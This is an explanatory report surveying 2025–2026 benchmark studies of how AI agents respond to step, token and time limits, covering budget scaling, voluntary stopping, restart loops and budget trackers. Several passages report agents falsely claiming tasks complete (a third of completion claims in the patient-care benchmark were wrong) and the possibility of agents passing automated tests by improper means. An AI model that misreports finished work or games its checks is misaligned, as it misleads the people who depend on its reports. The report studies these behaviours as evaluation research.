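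A larger budget also lets an agent give more answers. McFadyen and colleagues compared the share of runs whose first answer was correct with the share that produced a correct answer at any point. The difference ranged from 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath to 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On most benchmarks, a few extra answers produced nearly all of the gain, but Humanity's Last Exam required 12 or 13.

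Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points when the harness told the agent whether each one was correct and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, further answers added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically clear effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

The study credits each run with its best answer, so the gains without feedback overstate what a user would get, who would still have to work out which answer to trust. This matters less on SWE-Bench Pro, because agents that found a correct solution tended to keep it. A small pilot also suggested that another language model could often pick the best answer on some benchmarks.

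Some of the 14.2-point gain from further answers on HealthBench may also come from overly generous grades. A language model grades the answers. Compared with two stronger models, it was often too generous or too harsh, by similar amounts in each direction. The researchers conclude that these errors cancel out on average, but the best of several noisy scores still tends to be too high.

### One long run or ten short ones

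If an agent succeeds more often with ten times the budget, it may be building on its earlier work or simply getting more chances to find the answer. To separate these explanations, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten independent runs that had the same combined budget. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
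| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the agent has no tools or environment to work in, starting over worked much better than continuing a single run. The ten shorter runs began to outperform the one long run at a total budget of only about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 23,000 on HealthBench.

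The other benchmarks require the agent to build something up over many steps. On these, a single long run did better than fresh starts until the total budget was close to the cap, because a tenth of a small budget isn't enough to finish. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) did better with one long run even at the full 10 million tokens.

### Where extra budget adds nothing

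AISI suggests that extra budget helps most when agents can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent writing medical advice on HealthBench can't check its work this way. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons why HealthBench scores stayed flat as budgets rose, including gaps in the models' medical knowledge and limitations of the grader.

Extra steps may not help an agent that fails to learn from feedback. In *Learning from Trials and Errors*, Hong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a language model controlling a simulated household robot on tasks that included fitting objects into containers of limited size. After each action, the simulator reported whether it had worked. When the researchers gave their basic agent three times as many steps, its average success rate went from 8.8% to 8.5%. It returned to the same rooms and repeated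 the same failed placements.

The same basic agent succeeded 10.4% of the time in the paper's main results, so the small decline is probably noise. A version that evaluated possible actions in advance and updated the model's weights after failures succeeded 33.7% of the time. Each of its steps took about three times as long, so its total computing time was similar to that of the basic agent with three times the steps.

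*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on tasks such as arranging furniture in a 3D scene to match a photograph. Configurations that used more of their step budget tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Claude Opus 4.6 used 83% of its steps and GPT-5.4, at medium effort, used 33%, yet their scores were almost the same. But the study did not vary the budgets, and a model may need more steps when a task is difficult for it, so these results don't show how the same agent would perform with a higher cap.

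Even where success keeps rising, the extra budget may not be worth its price. AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed. It later rises, because in most of the remaining runs the agent has made a fatal mistake or is pursuing a dead end. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) argues that for teams defending real systems, performance at a given cost is more useful to know than peak ability.

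An evaluator trying to find the limits of an agent's ability would still want it to keep running well past the point where extra tokens cost more than the added success is worth.

### What the curves show about restraint

When success rises with the budget, a lower cap would have stopped at least some agents before they finished tasks they could complete. This is not evidence of a drive to continue for its own sake, since an agent that stops once its result is good enough would also have kept working on an unfinished task.

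The design of the study by McFadyen and colleagues rules out a stronger conclusion. The harness ended runs with feedback at the first fully correct answer and otherwise kept prompting the agent, so no agent could end a run by declaring itself finished.

How the runs ended is more informative. In the table, "repeated answer" means the harness's repetition guard ended the run. On every benchmark except FrontierMath, the guard acted only if the agent gave equivalent answers without using any tools between them.

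| Benchmark | No feedback: repeated answer | No feedback: cap reached | Feedback: correct | Feedback: repeated answer | Feedback: cap reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 98.1% | 1.9% | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 92.1% | 7.9% | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| TerminalBench | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
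| HealthBench | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Few runs reached the cap, except on TerminalBench. An agent that repeats its answer without feedback may believe it is right. But in 46% of the runs with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, the agent kept giving an answer it had been told was wrong, even though the prompt encouraged it to try something different and most of its budget was usually still available.

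HealthBench is the closest test of whether an agent will keep improving an acceptable result. In runs with feedback, the agent saw after each answer how many of the possible points it had earned. No run earned them all, so the agent could always have improved its score. Even so, nearly every run ended in repetition, and almost none used up the 10 million tokens. An agent determined to maximize its score would presumably have kept trying new versions.

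This evidence suggests that, at least on these tasks, the cap was not the only thing limiting the agents. It doesn't show that they would have stopped on their own. They may have had nothing new to try, and the guard may have stopped some just before they tried something different. The guard also used a small language model as its judge, which may have missed real changes in long medical answers.

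Some of the study's 13,366 successful runs may also have involved cheating, and the paper reports no check for it. Its check of the graders looked for correct answers marked wrong and wrong answers marked correct, but not for agents that passed a test by improper means. Automated tests decide whether a run succeeds on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, so an agent that fooled them would have received full credit. If larger budgets make such cheating more common, part of the measured gain does not reflect greater ability.

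## Whether agents use a larger budget, and what happens when they may not stop

McFadyen and colleagues used a harness that did not let agents end a run by declaring the work finished. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) raised the step cap for agents that could stop at any point.

Their benchmark has 600 computer tasks in which the agent's sources contradict each other. In one example, another agent reports, based on stale data, that a software release succeeded and urges sending live traffic to it, but the monitoring dashboard shows failing health checks. The agent being tested has to find out what is true, repair the system and complete closing steps such as releasing a lock on a shared resource. It passes only if it meets every required check. The reference solutions take about 10 steps on average, and the standard cap is 20.

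### Three responses to a higher step cap

Lai and colleagues ran six models on all 600 tasks with caps of 20, 30 and 40 steps, always at high reasoning effort. For each cap, the table gives the share of tasks passed and the share of runs that ended at the cap.

| Model | Passed, 20 steps | Passed, 30 steps | Passed, 40 steps | Ended at cap of 20 | Ended at cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
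| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.8% | 20.7% | 21.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.3% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 40.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18.5% | 23.5% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 10.0% | 13.0% | 89.2% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.8% | 19.0% | 29.2% | 66.8% | 19.2% |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained little from the extra steps. Doubling the cap raised their pass rates by 1.8 and 0.5 percentage points (11 and 3 tasks out of 600), differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

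However, these agents often hadn't finished the job. Opus 5 failed about three-quarters of the tasks under the 20-step cap, and in nearly all of those runs it stopped by itself, after an average of 11 steps. It often left out the end of the task. Even Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the highest scorer in the main comparison, failed more than 58% of the checks on closing steps, often because they forgot to release a lock or hand the task over. The cap can't explain why these runs were short, but they are weak evidence of restraint, because an agent that forgets a step hasn't chosen a modest result over a better one.

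Gemini 3.5 Flash used all its steps on 89% of the tasks when limited to 20 and on 44% when limited to 40. It used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands, and its reasoning per task grew from 8,826 to 23,206 tokens. Its pass rate still rose by 10 percentage points, more than either Claude model's.

The high reasoning-effort setting was partly responsible for what might look like a tendency in Gemini 3.5 Flash to work without limit. At low effort, with the original 20-step cap, the model passed 13.5% of the tasks, about the same share as at high effort with 40 steps.

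Gemini 3.8 Flash also ran out of steps on most tasks at first, but it used the extra ones well. Lai and colleagues describe it as competent but limited by the cap. It investigates at length, comparing logs and looking for visual evidence, before it changes anything. If the harness ends the run during the investigation, the agent fails however good its findings are. This may be why raising the cap from 30 to 40 steps added 10.2 points, while raising it from 20 to 30 added only 6.2.

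Under the 20-step cap, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored well below its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash. At 40 steps it was slightly ahead, but chance could explain the margin. At 60 steps its pass rate rose only a little further, to 30.7%.

With a 20-step cap, 67% of the agent's runs ended at the cap. That share fell to 47% at 30 steps, 19% at 40 and 3% at 60. Each figure estimates S(t), the share of runs that would continue past step t. With the 60-step cap, the agent stopped by itself on about 97% of the tasks. It averaged 32 tool calls per task with the 40-step cap and 35 with the 60-step cap.

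In this benchmark the agent is told its step budget, so the stated budget presumably rose with the cap. An agent that fits its work to the stated budget would have used far more than three extra calls when given 20 extra steps. Gemini 3.8 Flash seems instead to have its own stopping point, beyond the usual cap. An evaluator who tested it with only 20 steps could have wrongly concluded that it never stops by itself.

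### Unfinished work: stopping early or running out of time

Other benchmarks give the agent one fixed limit and record how the unsuccessful runs ended. Two of them point in opposite directions.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents that help patients obtain care, using 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one case, a patient with both Medicare and Medicaid needs a new walker, and the agent has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. The agent may take up to 150 actions, and its prompt shows how many remain. It can end the case at any time with the finish command, which submits a summary of its work.

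Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for 1,974 runs. In 1,053 of them, the agent did not achieve every required outcome. Of these, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called finish while required work was still open, and only 219 (21%) reached the limit. In 97% of the early finishes, the agent had performed at least one operation, meaning an action that changes something in the simulated case.

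Vasudevan and colleagues did not test a larger budget, but they think it might help the agents that reached the limit and probably would not help those that stopped early.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, found mostly the reverse. They gave 17 models 46 command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a faulty data pipeline, with a 90-minute limit. A grader scored each run between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.95 counted as success. Of 660 unsuccessful runs, 518 (79%) ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. In 124 (19%), the agent stopped by itself. Software errors ended the other 18.

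The total of 660 failures doesn't match the paper's other figures. Seventeen models on 46 tasks make 782 runs, of which 50 succeeded, leaving 732 failures. Even if none of the 72 missing runs timed out, timeouts would still account for 71% of the failures.

The agents that ran out of time were generally far from finished. Their scores averaged between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. Most of them would not have finished with a slightly longer limit.

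### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two studies share five models, so differences between models cannot fully explain why the results differ. One of the five, MiniMax M3, ran for an average of 90 minutes on the command-line tasks, which was the full time limit. On the patient cases, it stopped after an average of about 60 of its 150 allowed actions, although it fell short of the required outcomes in 72% of its runs.

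Models within a single benchmark differ in whether they use their full budget. In the patient cases, all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

Whether agents use their full budget also depends on how large the limit is relative to the task. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on their tasks for 90 minutes at a time and adjusted the tasks until they were hard but still solvable in principle. Tasks chosen this way will tend to fill the available time. Vasudevan and colleagues set their limit to prevent brute-force searching, and it was well above the 56 steps that runs took on average when they achieved every outcome without breaking a rule.

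The limits also count different things. In the later version of the command-line benchmark, agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model to respond, depending on the model. This waiting counts toward a time limit but not toward a limit on actions.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether the agent can see something to do next. An agent at a command line can run the program again, read the error and try another fix. In the patient cases, the agent must find out whom to contact, without a list of the required outcomes. Once it has no more leads, finishing may seem reasonable.

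An experiment by Vasudevan and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave two models a verified route through each case and counted the runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule. The share of such runs rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2, so these agents were evidently able to finish a long case. But the route gave them both the next step and the amount of work involved, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two had been missing.

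Agents also sometimes stop early on coding tasks. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to write whole Python libraries from a specification, lists premature termination among the main ways they fail.

Early stops also have different causes. Reviewers read the final summaries from the patient cases and found 717 that clearly claimed the case was complete, of which 233 (32%) were wrong. Claude Opus 5 was right in 88% of its claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 30%. Of all the summaries, 34% described some work as done and some as still open. These shares are approximate because the first two reviewers often disagreed on how to label a summary.

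An agent that wrongly reports success probably stopped because it believed it had met the target, like a satisficer that misjudges its results. An agent that hands over a list of open items knows it hasn't met the target, and has either given up or is leaving the rest to someone else. Both cases are recorded as voluntary stops.

Agents made the same misjudgment in some of the 124 command-line runs that they ended themselves. Fourteen of these runs had already reached a score of at least 0.75. On one legal task, seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with roughly 20 minutes left. The grader's stricter tests were hidden, so the agents had no direct sign that anything was missing.

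### Optimism about runs that will fail

An agent may also work until its time is up because it still expects to succeed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents can predict whether they will. They recorded complete runs by five models without enforcing a budget, then replayed each run, stopping at every step to ask the same model how much more budget it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare that the task had become impossible. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, multi-step information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse.

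In all 20 combinations of model and task type, the models more often underestimated than overestimated how much more budget they would need. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was used. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Lin and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a harness ended each run as soon as the model called the task impossible.

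| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved in failed runs | Wrong "impossible" answers in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

The rule would save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The last column counts individual answers, and one wrong answer is enough to end a run that would have succeeded. Most of the savings come from the longer tasks. The search runs were so short that they usually ended before the model recognized a failure.

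These results come from recorded runs in which nobody asked the agent, as it worked, whether it should continue. An agent that had to answer that question at every step might behave differently, and the questions would also use tokens.

A simple explanation for some of the persistence in the benchmarks is that the agents are too optimistic. If the agent in the web-page example that weighs further work against its likely benefit consistently overestimates its chances, it can keep working on a hopeless task until it reaches the cap, exactly as an agent would if it wanted the best result however much work it took.

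The agent may also persist partly because nothing in its loop prompts the model to reconsider. In about half of the failed runs in the table, the model called the task impossible at some point when asked, but the original agent had kept working past that point.

### Harnesses that reject a stop

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the next version of the command-line benchmark, tested 15 models on 77 tasks and doubled the time limit to three hours. When an agent claims to have finished before the limit, the harness checks the work and resumes the run if the check fails.

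The harness records these claims, so we can still see when an agent first tried to stop. GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring model, made its first claim after a median of 7 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol after 8, both less than a twentieth of the time available. Hunyuan hy4, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made no claim for an hour and a half or more.

Part of this difference comes from speed. Hunyuan hy4 takes 141 seconds per step and completes fewer than 80 steps in three hours, so a late claim doesn't necessarily mean it tried more things first.

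On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion 24 times on average and MiniMax M3 58 times. Across all models, 92% of the claims came from runs that never passed. Much of this share reflects the high failure rate. About 83% of all runs never passed, so if every agent had made one claim per run, 83% of the claims would have come from unsuccessful runs. Unsuccessful runs can also accumulate more claims, because a run continues after a false claim but ends after a correct one.

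An agent that repeatedly claims to have finished may not believe it has. After the first rejection, it has seen that a false claim does not end the run, so claiming again is an easy way to find out whether its latest change worked.

The early first claims also call for some caution. In the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's runs lasted 71 minutes on average. If half of them had ended within 8 minutes and the other half had used the full 90, the average would have been at most 49 minutes. So either the model made its claims later in the first version, or that version's harness handled them differently. The second version also has 31 new tasks, and some of them may lead the model to claim early.

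The extra time that the harness imposed helped raise the average score from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the run, and 42% of all successes came after the first hour. GPT-6 Astra benefited less from the later hours, as 34 of its 36 successes came in the first hour. But its median success took 24 minutes, so a harness that accepted its first claim would probably have ended some of those runs too soon.

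Continuing sometimes lowered the score. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a later move can spoil a good position.

Li and colleagues also estimate that a success in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one in the first. The third hour accounted for 51% of the estimated spending and 21% of the successes. The true ratio is probably lower than eight, because they priced the history resent at each step at the full rate, which providers often discount.

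OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) took a similar approach with much older models, asking agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. The agents had up to 12 hours but could submit their work early. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so, often because it judged the replication complete or had met a problem it thought it couldn't solve.

The researchers then built a second harness, IterativeAgent, which removed the option to submit early and prompted the model to work in small steps. The table gives the average replication score under each harness.

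| Model | Could submit early | Had to continue |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The score nearly doubled for one of the two OpenAI models and more than tripled for the other. Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score only slightly, to 26.0%, so most of its improvement came from the new harness.

IterativeAgent changed the prompt and also removed the option to stop, so the scores don't isolate the effect of either change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rarely stopped early, so it had little to gain from losing that option. The researchers suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

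The first harness, not the time limit, had concealed some of both OpenAI models' ability. An evaluator could have raised the time limit in that harness from 12 hours to 36 and seen little change from any agent that submitted after one hour.

### Restarting a coding agent in a loop

Programmers have found an even simpler way to keep an agent working. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, described a one-line script that gives a coding agent a prompt and restarts it with the same prompt each time it exits, until somebody stops the script. Other versions end when a test passes or after a set number of rounds.

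Each round begins with an empty context, so the agent learns what happened earlier only from the files and the record of changes that previous rounds left. Huntley reported using such a loop to build a compiler for a new programming language called Cursed.

In August 2025, a team at a hackathon ran several of these loops overnight. Their report, *We Put a Coding Agent in a While Loop and It Shipped 6 Repos Overnight*, says the loops produced about 1,100 saved changes across six projects for a little under $800. Much of the work was translating existing software libraries into other programming languages.

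According to the report, most agents wrote additional tests or kept updating their to-do lists after they finished the main work. One shut down its own process after it recognized that it was in an endless loop.

Every round of such an overnight session ended when an agent stopped by itself, so the script kept the work going, not the agent. To find out when the agent stops, an analyst has to count each round as a separate run.

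The additional tests are harder to interpret. They could be a sign of maximizing, since the agents went on improving something that already worked. But each agent had just received a prompt telling it to work on the project, so it was also following instructions.

These accounts are also anecdotes from enthusiasts. People are more likely to write about a loop that built a compiler than about one that ran all night without doing anything useful, and nobody ran the same projects without the loop for comparison.

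### Pauses to ask the user

The agent mostly works alone in the benchmarks above, but in ordinary use it can also stop to ask the user a question. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how often its coding agent, Claude Code, does this.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches. No budget forced these pauses, so they are evidence that agents sometimes limit their own work.

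The same study found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic took this as a sign that greater ability was not the only cause, and that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them.

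How long an agent works without stopping depends on the user as well as the agent. People who trust the tool more may assign larger tasks and approve more actions in advance, so the agent works longer even if it is no less inclined to stop. Anthropic was also studying its own product, whose instructions and permission settings affect when the agent asks the user.

When an agent asks which approach to take, the work is usually unfinished. Asking shows that the agent will hand control back when it is unsure what the user wants. It shows much less about whether the agent would stop once the result was good enough, because by then it may have nothing left to ask.

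## How agents respond to the budget they are told they have

When Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 60 steps instead of 40, the prompt presumably stated the new limit, but the agent made only about three more tool calls per task. Other agents respond much more strongly to the stated limit, including some that never come close to reaching it.

### Six models at eight time limits

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, making a concrete building cheaper, speeding up a database and forecasting storm surge. Each task has a time limit of 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. The solution the agent starts from scores 0, and the estimated best attainable result scores 100. A separate program grades the agent's last submission on cases the agent never saw.

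The researchers ran six models on every task at the full time limit and at seven shorter ones, each half as long as the one before, down to 1/128. On an eight-hour task, the shortest limit is under four minutes. The instructions stated the limit and the harness enforced it, so the stated and enforced limits always changed together.

The table shows the average share of the limit that each model used and the share of runs that the harness stopped. Some figures exceed 100% because the harness checks the clock only between steps.

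| Model | Time used at 1/128 | At 1/16 | At 1/2 | At full limit | Stopped by harness at 1/128 | At 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 88% | 82% | 87% | 86% | 27% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | 67% | 75% | 75% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 106% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 106% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 103% | 88% | 80% | 74% | 62% | 1% |
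| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 92% | 81% | 60% | 56% | 21% | 0% |

The two Claude models used roughly the same share of their time limit, whatever its length. For an eight-hour task, Opus's average shares work out to a little over two minutes at the shortest limit and six hours at the longest. If Opus had stopped once it had done what the task required, its share would have fallen steeply as the limit grew. Cole and colleagues infer that the Claude models plan around the limit they are given more than around the task.

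Opus stopped voluntarily in nearly all of its runs, so the cap did not directly limit it. But a number in the instructions largely determined when it stopped.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked almost to the end of every limit. At half the full limit, the harness stopped only 14% of Astra's runs and 5% of Sol's, because the models usually submitted just before the deadline. If runs were classified only by how they ended, these submissions would count as voluntary stops, and the GPT models would look nearly as self-limiting as the Claude models. But the GPT models knew when the cut-off would come, so submitting just before it is weak evidence that they would have stopped without it.

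When given longer time limits, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked longer but used a smaller share of the time allowed. Both models' runs were roughly 85% longer with the full limit than with half of it.

More time raised every model's score, though not equally.

| Model | Score at 1/128 | At 1/16 | At 1/4 | At 1/2 | At full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 14.3 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 |
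| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 9.5 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 17.7 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 |

Astra was well ahead of Fable 5.2 when time was short but ten points behind it at the full limit, so which model scored higher depended on the time limit the evaluator chose. Each doubling of the limit added about 5 points for the GPT models. For the Claude models, the gain per doubling grew from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

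Time used is also an imperfect measure of effort because it includes time spent waiting. In a sample of runs at 1/8 of the limit, the GPT models started about a third of their commands in the background and kept working while those commands ran. The Claude models did this with about one command in seven, and at longer limits they spent roughly half their time waiting for commands to finish.

### Telling Claude Opus 5.5 that it has more time

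These runs don't show whether the cap or the announcement made the difference. For Opus, Cole and colleagues could separate the two effects by running it many more times on two tasks with different limits and keeping everything else the same.

| Task | Stated limit | Runs | Average time worked | Gain over the next shorter limit, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | 4 hours | 96 | about 1.2 hours | – |
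| Aircraft design | 8 hours | 48 | 2.5 hours | 14.3 points (8.2 to 20.7) |
| Aircraft design | 16 hours | 48 | 8.9 hours | 10.8 points (2.1 to 19.3) |
| Storm-surge forecast | 4 hours | 48 | 2.3 hours | – |
| Storm-surge forecast | 8 hours | 48 | 3.4 hours | 7.1 points (3.6 to 10.5) |

The harness changed the real cap whenever the instructions changed the stated one. But no run in this comparison reached its cap, so the real cap could affect a run only through what the agent knew about it. The gains must therefore come from the stated limit, apart from chance and any difference between batches. Batch differences are a possible concern for the 16-hour runs, which took place three days after the 8-hour ones.

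With an eight-hour limit, 38 of the 48 aircraft runs and 40 of the 48 storm-surge runs finished within four hours, so most did not need the extra time. With a stated limit of four hours, Opus typically submitted its aircraft after about an hour.

Part of the explanation is in the logs. The aircraft task allows the agent only twelve simulated test flights. Opus always used all twelve, but it used them more slowly when the stated time limit was longer. The last flight came a median of 51 minutes into the four-hour runs and 79 minutes into the eight-hour runs. With 16 hours, Opus spaced its flights about four times as far apart as with eight, and it kept working for a median of 2.6 hours after the last one. It presumably learned more from each flight when it spent longer on the design between flights.

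The limit on test flights also makes the aircraft a less clear example of an agent stopping by itself. In the four-hour and eight-hour runs, Opus typically submitted 15 to 20 minutes after using its last test flight, with hours still left, and often explained that it could no longer check changes.

Cole and colleagues found that Opus stopped for a different reason on the four other tasks where they read its logs. It found its deadline in the first or second step and stopped when too little time remained to make another change and check it fully. When given half the time, it left 60–67% as many minutes unused as it did with the full time. An agent that stops for this reason hasn't necessarily decided that its result is good enough.

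By contrast, the stated limit had no visible effect on GLM-5.3's pace. On the aircraft task, it worked for an average of 1.57 hours when told it had 8 hours and 1.61 hours when told it had 16. Its scores under the two limits differed by no more than chance would explain. It also used its twelve flights and stopped about 16 minutes after the last one.

Researchers can save compute by scoring long runs at earlier points to estimate how agents would do with less time. On the aircraft task, this would probably have given far too high an estimate for a four-hour limit. Cutting off Opus's eight-hour runs at four hours would have left 38 of the 48 with their final scores, but fresh runs with a four-hour limit scored 14.3 points lower. The shortcut would have worked better on the building task and a task about arranging a program's code in memory, where runs with half the time scored about the same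 as full-length runs did at their halfway point.

### Stopping when no score counts as a pass

The OWE-Bench tasks have no pass mark, so they can show whether an agent keeps working after it reaches a good-enough result. An aircraft can nearly always be made to fly a little better, and a database to run a little faster, so the agent has to decide when to submit.

Agents often submitted with time remaining. In the main comparison, 91% of runs by 14 models ended with the agent's own final submission, and 59% of all runs ended that way with more than 10% of the time limit left. The best model averaged 54.6 points, so there was usually room for improvement. An agent trying to get the highest possible score would have continued if it recognized that it could still improve.

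Opus seems either to adjust its standard to the time it has or to plan around that time, with the quality following from the plan. It doesn't look like a satisficer with a fixed standard, which would have used the three spare hours under the four-hour limit to reach that standard. Opus instead submitted a worse aircraft design sooner.

However, Opus may have believed that it had met the same standard in both cases. Agents in this benchmark can't see their final scores, and they estimate them poorly. When Cole and colleagues gave each model the logs of its own runs and asked it to predict the runs' scores, the predictions averaged 21 points too high. On a task about compressing a stream of database changes, Opus stopped about an hour early because it believed little was left to gain.

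In a follow-up test, agents almost always resumed work when told to. The researchers gave each of 192 finished submissions by Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol to a new run of the same model and told it to improve the submission during one more hour. Only 5 of the 192 runs returned it unchanged. The average score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance, and Opus's score fell by about 5 points on one of the two tasks.

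When agents were also told to keep the original unless a change tested better, they returned 34 of the 192 unchanged, and the average final score was the same. Agents given an hour and asked to improve something will usually change it, even when the changes achieve very little.

Agents in the benchmark are instructed to achieve the best result they can, so one that works until the deadline may only be following instructions. Early stops are more informative, because they can't be explained by the agent having reached a pass mark.

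### Search agents without a running count

In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, raised the cap on a search agent's tool calls without showing it a running count of what remained. They used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The agent could search or open a page, with a separate cap on each, and could answer at any time.

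The first three rows of the table show Gemini 2.5 Pro without a count. The last row shows it with one.

| Cap per tool | Running count shown | Searches | Pages opened | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.9 | 0.60 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.8 | 1.33 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.2 | 1.36 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.5 | 1.09 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

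Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's search cap from 10 to 30 added about six searches per question, but raising it from 30 to 100 added less than half a search. The agent used all its searches on 9% of the questions with a cap of 30, and on none with a cap of 100. So on these questions it usually stopped on its own, at around 14 searches. According to Liu and colleagues, it stopped because it had concluded that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck.

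The increase in accuracy from 10.5% to 12.6% is harder to explain, because the agent searched only a little more. Some of the increase may come from the 9% of questions where the lower cap had interfered, and some may be noise, since the score at a cap of 100 varied by about 1.2 percentage points between repetitions.

A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, stopped later. It used all its searches on 43% of the questions when the cap was 30, 14% when it was 50 and 3% when it was 100. Its accuracy stayed between 9% and 10%, so searching longer barely helped.

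### Showing the agent what remains

Liu and colleagues then added the Budget Tracker. After each tool result, it inserts a line showing how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain, followed by a request to make the best use of them.

With the tracker and a cap of only 10, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of the questions correctly, about the same as the 12.6% it scored with a cap of 100 and no tracker. At the cap of 10, it made only slightly more searches with the tracker than without it, but opened nearly twice as many pages. With a cap of 100, the tracker raised accuracy to 14.6%, and accuracy continued to rise with larger caps. Two other models also did slightly better with the tracker, on this and two other sets of questions.

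The tracker's opening prompt also divides the budget into four levels and recommends a strategy for each. For example, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once when at least 70% of the budget is left, and one narrow query when 10–30% is left. The gains may come partly from this advice. Testing the advice with a false count, or the count without the advice, would show which one mattered.

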